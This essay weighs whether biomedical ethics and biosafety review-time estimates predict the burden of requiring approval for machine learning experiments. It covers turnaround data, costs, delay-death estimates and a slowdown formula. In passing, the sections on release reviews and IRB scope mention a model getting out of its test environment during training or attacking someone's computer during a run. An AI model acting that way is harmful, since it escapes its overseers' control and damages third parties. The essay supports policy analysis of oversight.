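# Why biomedical review burden estimates may mislead about reviewing machine learning experiments

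## How biomedical studies are approved and how machine learning experiments are run

Much biomedical research in the United States has required prior approval for about half a century, meaning that an experiment may not start until a reviewer has agreed to it. Two kinds of committee do most of the reviewing. An institutional review board (IRB), which most other countries call a research ethics committee, reviews research on human subjects. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with hazardous biological agents and with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have cut and rejoined in the laboratory.

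Machine learning has mostly had no counterpart to biomedical review. Researchers can start most experiments when they like, within their employer's budget and security rules. Some people now propose requiring approval for certain AI experiments, and those debating the idea often cite estimates from biomedicine, where researchers have long complained about the time and money that review takes. Whether those estimates apply to machine learning depends on what review committees do with an application and what a machine learning experiment involves.

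### A study on human subjects

The main US regulation on human subjects research is the Common Rule, so called because many federal agencies share it. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the version that took effect in July 2018.

A university researcher who studies sleep writes a protocol, the written plan that a committee approves, which may cover one study or years of related experiments. It describes whom she will recruit, what she will ask of them, what might go wrong and how she will obtain their consent. She sends it to the IRB's office, where staff check that nothing is missing and sort it by risk. The boards existed before their offices grew large. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for reform of the boards, traces that growth to federal inspections in the late 1990s and early 2000s.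 Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff for a system that had depended on unpaid faculty volunteers.

The next step depends on the study. If the researcher only wants adults to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about their sleep, her study is exempt from most of the HHS rule. Other exempt categories include ordinary classroom research and taste tests of food. An administrator usually still confirms that the study fits an exempt category. If the researcher records names next to answers that could harm participants, the study is exempt only if the IRB first checks how she will protect their privacy.

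If she also wants saliva samples, her study can go to expedited review, which is open to listed kinds of research that carry no more than minimal risk. HHS defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in a routine examination. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, can approve the study or ask for changes without a meeting. Only the full board can reject it. Expedited review is not necessarily fast, because the regulation sets no deadline for the decision.

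According to IFP, all interventional clinical trials, such as a trial of a new sleeping pill, go to full-board review. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. To approve a study, a majority of members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor. Among other things, the members must find that the design keeps risks to subjects low, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the researcher will choose subjects fairly and obtain proper consent.

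The board can approve the trial, refuse it, or require changes before approving it, such as a plainer consent form or an extra blood test. The researcher revises the protocol and resubmits it, sometimes more than once. HHS does not allow a covered, federally supported study to begin until the institution has certified the board's approval. The researcher must also get the board's approval for any later change to the trial, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. Minor changes can go through expedited review. The board reviews the trial again at least once a year until little remains except data analysis.

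### A recombinant-DNA project

Biosafety committees follow a different set of rules, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA. NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research, makes compliance with them a condition of its grants. The current edition (NIH, 2024) sorts experiments into six categories by who must agree to them and when.

A microbiologist might want to put the gene for a glowing protein into *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, so that she can follow it under a microscope. Because the bacterium can make people ill, her IBC must approve the work before it starts. She files a registration document that states the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host organism, the vector (the carrier that takes the gene into the host), the protein she expects the bacterium to make, and the containment she will use. Containment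 means the physical barriers and working practices that keep an organism from escaping. NIH grades it from level 1 to level 4, and an experiment like hers usually runs at level 2.

The committee has at least five members, two of whom must come from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. It assesses the containment level itself instead of relying on the researcher's assessment. It also examines the facilities, procedures and staff training, and it reviews the project periodically after approving it. An IRB would have no role here because the research enrolls no participants. The people at risk are laboratory staff and, if containment fails, people living nearby.

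Other experiments need more or less review than this. An experiment that would make a microbe resistant to a drug, in a way that could weaken doctors' ability to control a disease, needs approval from both the IBC and the NIH director, and NIH must first publish the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment. Some experiments need only a notice to the IBC when they begin, and others are exempt.

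The biosafety system has no expedited route. When a project needs approval, the committee cannot delegate the decision to one member. NIH (2026) proposed in August to allow such delegation for listed classes of lower-risk work, in a draft policy open for comment until October 19, 2026.

### A day of machine learning research

A machine learning model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the model's output closer to some target. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation job with fixed code, data and settings, so changing even one setting makes it a different run.

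A researcher who wants a small language model to learn faster might start the morning by checking plots from jobs she ran overnight. Each plot shows the loss, a measure of the model's error that should fall during training. In one plot, the loss fell faster than usual and then rose sharply. She suspects that the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, is too high, so she lowers it, changes a few lines of code and runs the job again on a small model. Most of her work consists of small runs like this one, many of which finish within hours. If the new curve looks hopeless after twenty minutes, she stops the job and tries something else.

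By the afternoon the change seems to help, but she has tried it at only one learning rate. She writes a short script that launches the same job dozens of times with different combinations of settings, which researchers call a sweep. She may think of the sweep as one experiment, though it consists of dozens of runs, so a rule requiring approval for "each experiment" would need to specify whether that refers to the whole sweep or to each run.

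A researcher will also want to run an evaluation, in which she gives a trained model a set of tasks and scores its answers without changing its weights. The tasks can range from solving school mathematics problems to using a computer to break into a mock company network.

She has a goal and a rough plan throughout, but on Monday she could not have listed the runs she will launch on Thursday, because each result shapes her next choice. Laboratory biologists also work this way, at least in part, but they have to wait for cells to grow before they have anything to look at.

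Reinforcement learning (RL) runs also matter for any approval rule. In these runs, training software scores a model's actions and adjusts the model to score higher. For example, a model learning to program might write and execute code, and the software would reward it according to how many tests the code passes. A model that only learns to predict text does nothing else during training, but a model in an RL run may be operating real software, sometimes with a network connection, long before anyone has decided whether it is fit for customers.

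A frontier training run lasts weeks or months and produces or substantially extends a developer's most capable model. It uses a large share of the company's computers, and a team prepares for it with many smaller runs. Managers have to commit the machines and the money, so a run of this size involves some form of internal approval, whether or not the managers consider safety when they give it.

### Approval before an experiment and approval before a release

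AI companies commonly test a new model to decide whether it is safe enough to release. That review covers a finished product, whereas the comparison with IRBs and IBCs concerns approval before an experiment. If a release decision takes an extra month, customers wait but researchers can carry on with their next runs, while a wait for approval of an experiment delays whatever the researcher would have learned from it. A release review also comes too late to stop a model from getting out of its test environment during training.

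Ethics checks at scientific conferences also come late. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared this requirement with IRB review and classed the IRB as early and the conference as late. That year, NeurIPS reviewers passed 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers after the experiments were finished. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

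### Why IRBs see so little AI research

An IRB has authority only over research that involves human subjects. HHS defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. If a computer scientist trains a model to rank job applicants and watches twenty volunteers use it, the volunteers are human subjects. The thousands of applicants the model may later reject are not, because she is not studying them. Her use of training data may not require IRB review either. Information that people have made public is generally not "private" under the regulation, and research that reuses publicly available identifiable information is exempt.

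Even when a board does review a study, HHS directs that it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it weighs the risks. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) emphasize this clause in *ESR*, an account of a separate review process that they built for AI proposals at Stanford University. They concluded that most AI research falls outside the purview of IRBs, which guard against risks to human subjects and not to human society. The clause does not cover every harm that worries people about AI experiments. If a model attacks somebody's computer during a run, for example, the damage is not a long-range effect of knowledge. But the IRB's criteria still miss that harm, because the computer's owner is not a research subject. The biosafety committee, which considers risks to the neighbors, is a closer parallel here.

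The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. Drug companies that fund their own studies still need review because, as IFP explains, the Food and Drug Administration requires it for clinical investigations of the products it regulates. An AI company that trains models with its own money has generally faced no equivalent requirement.

In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) report that since 2006, fewer than 0.8% of papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, had sought IRB approval. They searched the field's main archive for phrases such as "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form", and read the 210 papers they found up to 2019. They judged that 94% of these had obtained approval, but 29 of the 210 mentioned only a consent form and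 no board, so the true share may be a little lower. The rate of seeking approval was rising. It was under 1.3% for the years since 2016, and 1.7% at the field's leading conference in 2020.

This figure doesn't measure rule-breaking, because the total includes many papers that involved no human subjects and needed no approval. The search also misses any approval that a paper didn't mention, though Santy and colleagues thought such omissions were unlikely to be common. The data stop in 2020, before language models became mass-market products and just before the field's conferences added ethics questions to their submission forms.

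Santy and colleagues looked closely at 58 papers, excluding those from workshops. Researchers had sought approval to collect data in 24 of them, to have people annotate data in 20 and to run user studies in 12, with some papers counted more than once. They had sought approval for a whole system in only one paper. Among 841 papers from industry between 2012 and 2020, only one mentioned a review board or anything like it.

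The few NLP researchers who went to an IRB did so because of the people who supplied or labeled their data, and almost never because of the model they meant to train. Machine learning researchers therefore have very little experience of their own from which to estimate the burden of getting runs approved, so people who want an estimate turn to fields with decades of such experience. If AI experiments needed prior approval, would biomedical experience predict the burden?

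## What estimates of biomedical review burden measure

An estimate of review burden may count the days an application takes, the money a review costs, the hours researchers spend on compliance, or the deaths that follow when a useful result arrives late. People who argue about research regulation quote all four, sometimes as if they measured the same thing. Silberman and Kahn (2011) surveyed the evidence on IRBs in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*. They found enough to conclude that review imposes a burden, but too little to say how large it is. They made an exception for studies at several hospitals, where they thought separate reviews by local boards were likely to be burdensome.

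### Days from submission to approval

Days are the easiest of the four to count, because an IRB office can take them from its own records. At a large Veterans Affairs (VA) medical center, two analysts went through the files on all 103 new protocols submitted between June 2009 and May 2011 and counted the calendar days from first submission to final approval. The median was 131 days for full-board review, 85 for expedited review, and 82 for exempt studies, so exemption saved almost no time over expedited review. Expert panels had recommended a target of 60 days. IFP uses this one hospital as its benchmark for institutional boards in general, based on informal conversations with academics.

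Two universities that post their own figures report shorter waits. Boston University's IRB office updates its web page, *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*, every quarter. UT Southwestern, a medical center in Dallas, charts monthly medians in *New Study Median Turnaround Time*. The table compares their figures with the VA hospital's.

| Median calendar days from submission to decision | Full-board | Expedited | Exempt |
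|---|---|---|---|
| VA medical center, 2009–2011 | 131 | 85 | 82 |
| UT Southwestern, lowest and highest month, December 2023 to December 2024 | 38–85 | 24–51 | 9–25 |
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |

One could cite 5 days to show that expedited review is fast or 85 days to show that it is slow. These figures come from different institutions reviewing different studies, so the gap does not prove that boards have become faster since 2011. The Boston full-board figure also rests on only nine reviews, one of which took 109 days. Review times vary even within one office. At UT Southwestern, the full-board median was 38 days in August 2024 and 85 days in October.

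Differences between studies explain only part of the variation. In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) followed CENTER-TBI, an observational study of traumatic brain injury whose investigators submitted the same protocol in 18 countries. No board rejected the study. Among the 58 hospitals with usable dates, the median wait for approval was 114 days, and the middle half waited between 75 and 224 days. Hospitals in Serbia and Romania had approval after one day, while one in the United Kingdom waited 535 days.

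The 114 days is a median across hospitals, not across boards as the paper's title suggests. France approved the study once for the whole country, after 98 days, and that decision counts seven times in the median because seven French hospitals took part. Review time also depended on how a country organized its reviews. The median was 50 days where the hospital's own committee decided, and 189 days where a central committee approved the study first and each further hospital then had to repeat the full review.

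Since 2018 NIH has required a single IRB for the multisite studies it funds in the United States, to eliminate this sort of repetition. IFP cites a pilot in INVESTED, a trial that compared two influenza vaccines in patients with heart disease, as evidence that the change saves time. The 13 hospitals that handed their review to a central board got approval after 81 days on average, while the one hospital in the comparison that kept its own review took 121 days. The gap could arise because that one hospital was slow, even if central review is no faster.

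These figures all describe IRBs and should not stand in for figures on biosafety committees. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, come closest to linking the two. They analyzed 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and found that trials which also needed biosafety review took a median of 81 days to get IRB approval, among the longest times in the study. This figure measures the time to IRB approval and does not show how long the biosafety committee took or whether the two reviews ran at the same time. A trial that needs biosafety review may also be harder for an IRB to judge for other reasons. The microbiologist who wants to make *Salmonella* glow needs no IRB approval, so IRB turnaround times cannot predict her wait. The biosafety half of the comparison with AI therefore needs separate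 data.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Nearly all of these counts begin at submission, when the researcher may already have spent months on the application. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports on the eMERGE network, a group of US medical centers studying genomic medicine. Sites spent a median of 60 days between starting to develop a protocol and submitting it, then waited a median of 32 business days (about six and a half weeks) for approval. The fastest approval took 11 business days, but it followed several years of discussions that included the IRB's leadership.

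Estimates of review time can vary widely depending on when counting starts and ends. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that the 14 sites in a multisite study called STAR-2 took an average of 45 days to submit the application after receiving the study documents, 14 days to get approval, and another 30 days to start the study. It would be accurate for a critic to cite the whole period of about 89 days, or for the IRBs to cite only the 14 days from submission to approval.

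Review accounts for only some of the time researchers spend preparing a submission. A hospital that plans to draw blood from patients needs a written plan even without review, so the IRB adds only the extra documents and polish. A machine learning researcher who doesn't know what she will run later in the week has no such plan. Writing one would be mostly new work, so an estimate that counts time only from submission would understate her burden more than the hospital's.

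IFP describes an extreme case in which approval took two and a half years for a study of a rare disease using samples already in a biobank. Such a study would normally qualify for exempt or expedited review. The university steered the researchers toward using an "IRB writer" on its staff rather than writing their own application, and the writer took six months to produce a first draft. Measuring review time from submission would leave out those six months.

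Offices also differ on when they stop counting review time. Mahidol University in Thailand has reported that its ethics committee takes about 30 days to review new protocols that need a meeting. According to *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, that count stops when the committee first notifies the researcher, who still cannot begin if the notice asks for changes.

Approval times can also include reviews by committees other than the IRB, and these can take up most of the total. In a nationwide VA study that sought permission from 48 facilities, the median approval time per facility was 255 days in the first phase of recruitment. It fell to 94 days in the second, mainly because the coordinating center had hired an experienced IRB specialist. The IRBs took only two to four weeks of that time, according to *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial*.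 The facilities' research and development committees took most of the rest, though many of them asked for much the same paperwork as the IRBs. At the VA hospital with the 103 protocols, the equivalent committee took a median of 15 days. IRB review could therefore account for most of a "VA approval" time or very little of it, depending on the hospital.

These medians also leave out studies that had not finished review. The eMERGE figure excludes a protocol that had gone through two resubmissions and was still waiting after seven months. Caligiuri and colleagues counted only trials that arrived on or after January 1, 2014 and won approval by December 31 of that year, so a trial that took longer than a year could not appear in their data. They report that the median fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 by the third, while the IRB directors were receiving monthly feedback. Some of that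 fall may be real, but some may come from the cutoff, because trials that arrived later in the year had to be approved faster to be counted. Approval times also exclude studies that researchers abandoned or never proposed because they expected trouble with the board.

### How much of the wait belongs to the researcher

Turnaround times usually include the days when researchers have the application back for changes. In New South Wales in 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with committees and 32 with researchers (Hunter, 2015, *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*).

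The split between investigators' time and reviewers' time varies widely. At the VA hospital, slow replies from investigators caused 80% of the extreme delays. In CENTER-TBI, Timmers and colleagues found that researchers accounted for more than two-thirds of the time to first approval in Norway and Denmark, whereas in France the committee accounted for 95%. At Boston University, the median full-board application spent 21 days with the IRB office and one day with the investigator, although one investigator kept an application for 53 days.

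The days a researcher spends responding to the board are well spent if the board caught a real flaw in the study. If it only wanted a different font on the consent form, those days are a burden of review, as is time spent waiting for the IRB. These figures don't separate the two cases. They do suggest that a machine learning team able to answer questions the same day would avoid a good part of the wait that some biomedical researchers report, though not the part due to the committee.

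Turnaround also differs from review delay, the time work spends waiting for a decision, not counting waiting that overlaps with other necessary preparation. If a hospital spends two months negotiating a contract with a drug company while the IRB spends six weeks on the protocol, the review delay is zero. Caligiuri and colleagues cite an earlier study of cancer trials in which IRB approval made up less than a quarter of the time needed to open a trial. Most published turnaround times don't include information about what else was happening during the review.

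This may be why researchers do not always object to these waits. At Boston University, 91% of survey respondents in the first half of 2026 agreed that the review time was acceptable given the details of their protocol. The responses covered 92 protocols at an office that is fast by published standards, so they are weak evidence about slower boards. But they show that a wait of days or weeks need not bother a researcher whose study will run for years.

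### Money and hours

The cost of running a university's IRB is hard to look up. IFP explains that universities pay for their boards out of the overhead they charge on federal grants, where the IRB's share is pooled with other expenses. Many universities do post the fees they charge drug companies for a review, so IFP compared the fees of 44 research universities with those of three independent boards, which review studies for anyone who pays. The two groups charged similar amounts for a first review, but the independent boards charged more for continuing reviews.

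These fees are prices for one kind of customer, and the cost of a review may be higher or lower. They also leave out the researcher's own time. IFP campaigns for a right to choose independent boards, so it has an interest in showing that they are affordable. Still, its figures are hard to read as evidence of a heavy financial burden. One independent board said it would probably have treated the two-and-a-half-year biobank study as exempt, in about seven days and for a single fee of $1,105. IFP puts the average cost of a typical large NIH grant at $664,000 a year, so the fee would be less than 0.2% of one year's funding. IFP itself says the largest costs come from delay, through missed enrollment windows and idle staff.

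Timmers and colleagues give a much larger figure of $107,544 for the direct cost of an IRB review and approval in the United States, with $82,610 in fees and $24,934 in labor. They took it from a 2010 paper by Ravina and colleagues, whose title refers to local IRB review of a multicenter trial. The figure therefore appears to cover many boards reviewing one trial, which would make it far too high as an estimate for a single review.

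Estimates of researchers' hours have a similar problem of scope. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of federal agencies and research institutions, surveys faculty about their workload, and critics of regulation often quote the share of research time that respondents spend on administration. That share combines ethics review with all the other administrative work for a federal grant, including proposals, budgets and staffing, so it doesn't measure how much time ethics review takes.

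Reviewers also spend hours that fee schedules and applicant surveys don't fully capture. At Mahidol, an average of 11 members attend each meeting on clinical studies, and the committee's meetings last about three hours. That is about 33 hours of expert time per meeting, excluding time spent reading applications beforehand. For AI experiments, reviewer time could be the scarcer resource if the people competent to judge a run are those who would otherwise be designing one.

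### Deaths from late results

The most alarming estimates count patients who died because research was delayed. Several critics of ethics review have adopted a calculation by Whitney and Schneider about ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. The treatment cut vascular deaths over five weeks by 42%. Whitney and Schneider estimated how many Americans died because the result came later than it might have.

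As Hunter sets out their method, it multiplies four numbers:

- 19,633 eligible patients a month
- 5.6 fewer deaths for every 100 patients treated
- 8 months of delay
- a 75-point rise in the percentage of eligible patients who received the treatment

The published estimate is 6,538 deaths (the rounded inputs give slightly more). The number of patients comes from the roughly 760,000 people admitted to US hospitals with heart attacks in 1987, about 31% of whom would have been eligible. The last number reflects a change in practice, from fewer than 1% of American cardiologists using the treatment before the trial to 76% of eligible patients getting it ten years later. Doctors took it up gradually, but the method can multiply the delay by the final level of use because it assumes that an earlier result would have moved the whole process forward by eight months without changing its pace.

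The eight-month delay was calculated from enrollment rates, not from records of IRB review. The United States enrolled about 12 patients a month in ISIS-2, while the United Kingdom enrolled 177. If American hospitals had matched the British number, the trial would have reached full enrollment eight months sooner. Whitney and Schneider blamed the difference on consent rules. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form, whereas a British doctor could just mention that the patient would be taking part in research. They acknowledged that they could not prove how much of the delay the rules had caused. The estimated number of deaths also depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. One of the trial's investigators preferred a delay of six months, which would give about 4,900 deaths. If the United States had enrolled as many patients per head of population as the United Kingdom, the trial would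 have ended 20 months sooner, and the same calculation would give more than 16,000 deaths.

The best-known estimate of deaths from "IRB delay" counts deaths from a delay caused by a consent requirement. IFP nevertheless offers it as an example of the harm done by slow IRB reviews. Hunter objects that researchers ought to obtain informed consent whether or not a committee makes them, so at least some of this delay, and perhaps most of it, comes from treating patients properly. When he replaces the eight months with the 77 days that applications spent in review in New South Wales, the estimate falls to 2,087 deaths, which still assumes that every day of review delayed the result by a day.

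ISIS-2 is also unusual because it found a large benefit from a cheap treatment for a very common emergency. Delaying a trial that finds no benefit does not cause deaths in this way, and nobody knows beforehand which trials will succeed. An estimate of deaths from review delays across the whole system would therefore have to average over the unsuccessful trials too. Whitney and Schneider said that few trials resemble ISIS-2, but people who quote them tend to leave this out.

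Hunter's main argument is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research stays roughly the same and presumably saves roughly as many lives. The argument seems right about the amount of research but less convincing about its timing. If every trial in a country finished 77 days late, the country would still complete as many trials each year, but each new treatment would reach patients 77 days later, and some patients would die in the meantime.

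His argument does apply to machine learning when a researcher has several unrelated projects, because she can work on one while another waits. It fails when her next run depends on the result of the previous one, because she then has nothing useful to start and the wait slows down the whole line of work.

### Whether IRBs delay trials at all

Even the claim that ethics review slows research has been disputed this year. In May, Pearce (2026) argued in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* that delays from ethics approval kill far more people than they protect, and proposed letting terminally ill patients decide for themselves which experimental risks to accept. But much of his evidence concerns how long drug regulators take to let companies sell a drug, such as a median lag of 1,004 days between US and Chinese approval of drugs for rare diseases, and 649 days between US and Japanese approval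 of certain cancer drugs. A faster IRB would not have changed those lags, because an IRB decides whether a study may go ahead.

Min-Fu Tsan then published a criticism, and Pearce (2026) answered it in July in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*. By Pearce's account, Tsan objected that no evidence showed IRB review delays clinical trials. Tsan conceded that the system might have caused some delay in the past, but argued that the single-IRB rule had since removed the delays from multiple reviews. Pearce replied that the rule does not cover most industry trials or studies at a single site, and that research since 2018 had found it often moved the burden elsewhere or increased it. The INVESTED pilot supports him a little, because hospitals that gave up their own review reported higher initial costs and more administrative work while they learned the new process.

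Pearce cited a multisite study in which central IRB approval came a median of 216 days after the kickoff call, and a stroke trial whose sites opened a median of 784 days after the first submission to a regulatory authority. Neither figure isolates the delay caused by the IRB, because the 216 days include whatever preparation followed the call, and the 784 include regulatory review and every other step before a site could open. Tsan's position, at least as Pearce reports it, goes too far in the other direction. Clinical trials under FDA rules cannot begin without IRB approval, and boards often take weeks or months to give it, so they have almost certainly held up some trials that were otherwise ready.

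Pearce thinks his strongest evidence may come from a board that cut its turnaround from 63 days to 18.8 by reviewing applications in "real time". Much of the 63 days was therefore avoidable, but trials did not necessarily begin 44 days sooner, since some may also have been waiting for contracts, drugs or staff. To measure the delay directly, someone would have to compare when similar trials enrolled their first patients under faster and slower boards.

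## Review delay compared with the length of an experiment

A wait of 22 days, the recent full-board median at Boston University, hardly matters to a researcher whose trial will run for three years. It matters a great deal to someone whose experiment takes four hours. The argument that biomedical figures understate the burden of reviewing AI experiments starts from this difference. It has three premises and a conclusion:

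1. Review delay in biomedicine is small beside the length of the study under review.
2. A machine learning experiment takes hours.
3. Each machine learning experiment would need its own approval.
4. Therefore the same delay would slow machine learning far more than it slows biomedicine.

The wording of the rule would determine whether each run needs its own approval. The claims about how long studies and experiments last are empirical, and each is true of only some work.

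### How long biomedical studies take

Clinical trials take years mostly because researchers have to recruit patients and then wait for outcomes. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, plus the time needed for recruitment. *What Is Ailing Oncology Clinical Trials?* (Mittal, Moore et al., 2024) reports that more than 80% of US clinical trials fail to finish on time and that more than 20% finish over six months late. A few weeks of IRB review is a small part of the total time.

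Experiments in laboratory biology vary more in length. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks and her pups need at least another six to mature, so a biologist who has to breed mice with a particular gene waits about two months for each generation. In the standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer, researchers dose rats or mice for about two years. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, and experiments on them tend to take days or weeks. *Salmonella* bacteria can double in about half an hour in a rich broth, so the microbiologist who wants glowing *Salmonella* could insert the gene one day and look for glowing colonies the next.

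Her experiments are therefore not much longer than many machine learning runs. If her biosafety committee took 22 days to review each one, she would spend nearly all her time waiting. She doesn't, because the committee approves a whole project, which can include many experiments. The claim that biomedical review is short compared with the work is true of trials and long animal studies even if each needs its own approval, but it is true of work on bacteria only because one approval covers many experiments.

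### What else holds up a trial

IRB review may not delay a trial at all, because a hospital has many other things to do before it can enroll a patient. David Dilts traced every step of opening a cancer trial at Vanderbilt University's cancer center. Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials* describes what he and his colleagues found in the records of more than 200 protocols from January 2001 to June 2005. The median time to open a trial was 171 days. The IRB process took a median of 47 days, scientific review took 70, and contracts took 78.5.

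Almost everyone had told Dilts beforehand that the IRB was the main obstacle. He suspects that researchers blame the board because they have to answer its comments, while other people negotiate the contract for them. Still, he didn't think the boards were efficient. His team counted more than 110 steps in opening a trial and judged that half of them added value, but less than a third of the steps involving the IRB did. At one organization, staff might spend a day making 25 paper copies of every protocol and sorting them into envelopes.

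The medians for the three processes add up to 195.5 days, more than the 171 days for the whole. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but the gap suggests that some of this work went on at the same time. Any overlap with the IRB's part would bring the review delay below 47 days.

Norman Goldfarb, who edited a journal on clinical research practice, disagreed with Dilts. He cited one month of 2007 figures from Quintiles, a company that runs trials for drug makers. At hospitals and clinics that used a local IRB, contracts took 121 days and the "regulatory" process took 157, compared with 28 and 44 days where a central IRB did the review. Goldfarb took the regulatory figures as evidence about the boards, though "regulatory" may cover other paperwork too.

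He also pointed out that the steps affect each other. A hospital has little reason to hurry its contract if it has just missed an IRB meeting and the next one is four weeks away, or to hurry its IRB application if it expects months of contract talks. Records showing that the two steps overlapped therefore don't prove that the board caused no delay, since the lawyers might have finished sooner if they had expected a quick decision from it.

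*Streamlining and cycle time reduction of the startup phase of clinical trials* (Abu-Shaheen, Al Badr and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight drug trials at a hospital in Riyadh took an average of 24.8 weeks to get from the confidentiality agreement to IRB approval. The IRB accounted for 7.5 of those weeks. Researchers had to get approval from the pharmacy and the laboratory before they could submit to the IRB. The hospital then set deadlines and let researchers submit to all three at once, among other changes. The next five trials took an average of 13.5 weeks, 11.3 fewer than before, but the IRB's own time fell by only 0.9 weeks, to 6.6.

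With only 13 trials, that improvement could easily be due to chance, as the paper's statistical test confirms. But it fits Dilts's warning that an organization can't open studies twice as fast just by halving its IRB time. IRB review may delay trials more in other places. Mittal and colleagues cite a US center where trials took a median of 182 days to open, and they say that most steps in opening a cancer trial happen one after another. Where that is so, each day of IRB review delays the opening by a day. At Vanderbilt, review could have delayed trials by between zero and 47 days, and even 47 days is only about 4% of a three-year trial.

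### How long machine learning experiments take

Some machine learning experiments take minutes. Fortune (2026) described a test in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself in many steps) look for ways to train a small language model faster. The agent ran 700 experiments in two days, an average of one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. Researchers run such small-scale experiments because the results can carry over to larger models, as they did here.

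Other kinds of training take longer. Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, might take minutes for a small model and days for a large one. RL runs vary even more in length because the model has to act before the software can score it. A small model can learn a simple puzzle in an afternoon, but a large model learning to do long programming tasks may need weeks.

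A whole research project can now take less time than a typical review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, published in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings on a common forum. They worked for 800 hours in total, or less than four days each if they divided the time evenly. A 22-day review would have lasted about six times as long. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap that the project set out to close, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. Anthropic chose this example to publish, so it may be far from typical.

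Frontier training runs are much longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training time for 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Long runs are not new. Epoch AI also lists a language model from 2010 that trained for 21 days, though the same list includes an image model from 2011 that trained for about four hours.

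Training runs probably won't become as long as clinical trials, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates when a developer with a fixed budget and deadline should start training to get the most computation. A later start leaves less time to train but buys more computation per dollar. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, the two effects balance when the run lasts 1/*g* years.

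With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, the limit is about three and a half years. Epoch AI's newer estimate also includes progress in algorithms. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times. The combined continuous rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year, which gives a limit of 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027.

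Small experiments far outnumber frontier runs, so nearly all runs are short. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Karpathy's single agent ran 700 experiments in two days.

The final runs use more of the computing, but still a minority of it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% of the budgets at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Besides four-hour experiments, the rest paid for generating training data and for training models that the companies never released. Epoch AI also excludes from "final training" the trial runs that developers use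 to prepare for a big one, some of which may be large.

The OpenAI estimate may also be out of date, since Epoch AI says the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The claim that machine learning experiments take hours is therefore fair for most runs but not for the largest ones, and longer runs may account for much of the computing.

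### Experiments that AI agents run

AI companies now run experiments on a much larger scale than Karpathy did. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total working time was less than the humans'.

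These figures measure agents and hours, not experiments, and many of the agents are writing code or looking for faults in it. OpenAI does report that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since it began tracking in January 2025. But it also reports having much more computing power than in 2025, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

Review delays matter more when agents run the experiments, because agents shorten the gaps between them. If a run finishes at eleven at night, a person will probably look at the result the next morning, but an agent can start the next run at once. A two-day wait for review could therefore keep an agent from running hundreds of experiments, where a human researcher would miss one or two.

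### The slowdown factor

A simple formula combines these durations. Let *T* be the time from the start of one experiment to a result that can guide the next, *D* the review delay, and *n* the number of successive experiments that one approval covers. Without review, a sequence of *N* experiments takes *NT*. With review, the researcher waits *N/n* times, for *D* each time, so the sequence takes *NT + ND/n*. Dividing the time with review by the time without it gives the slowdown factor *S*:

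*S* = 1 + *D*/(*nT*)

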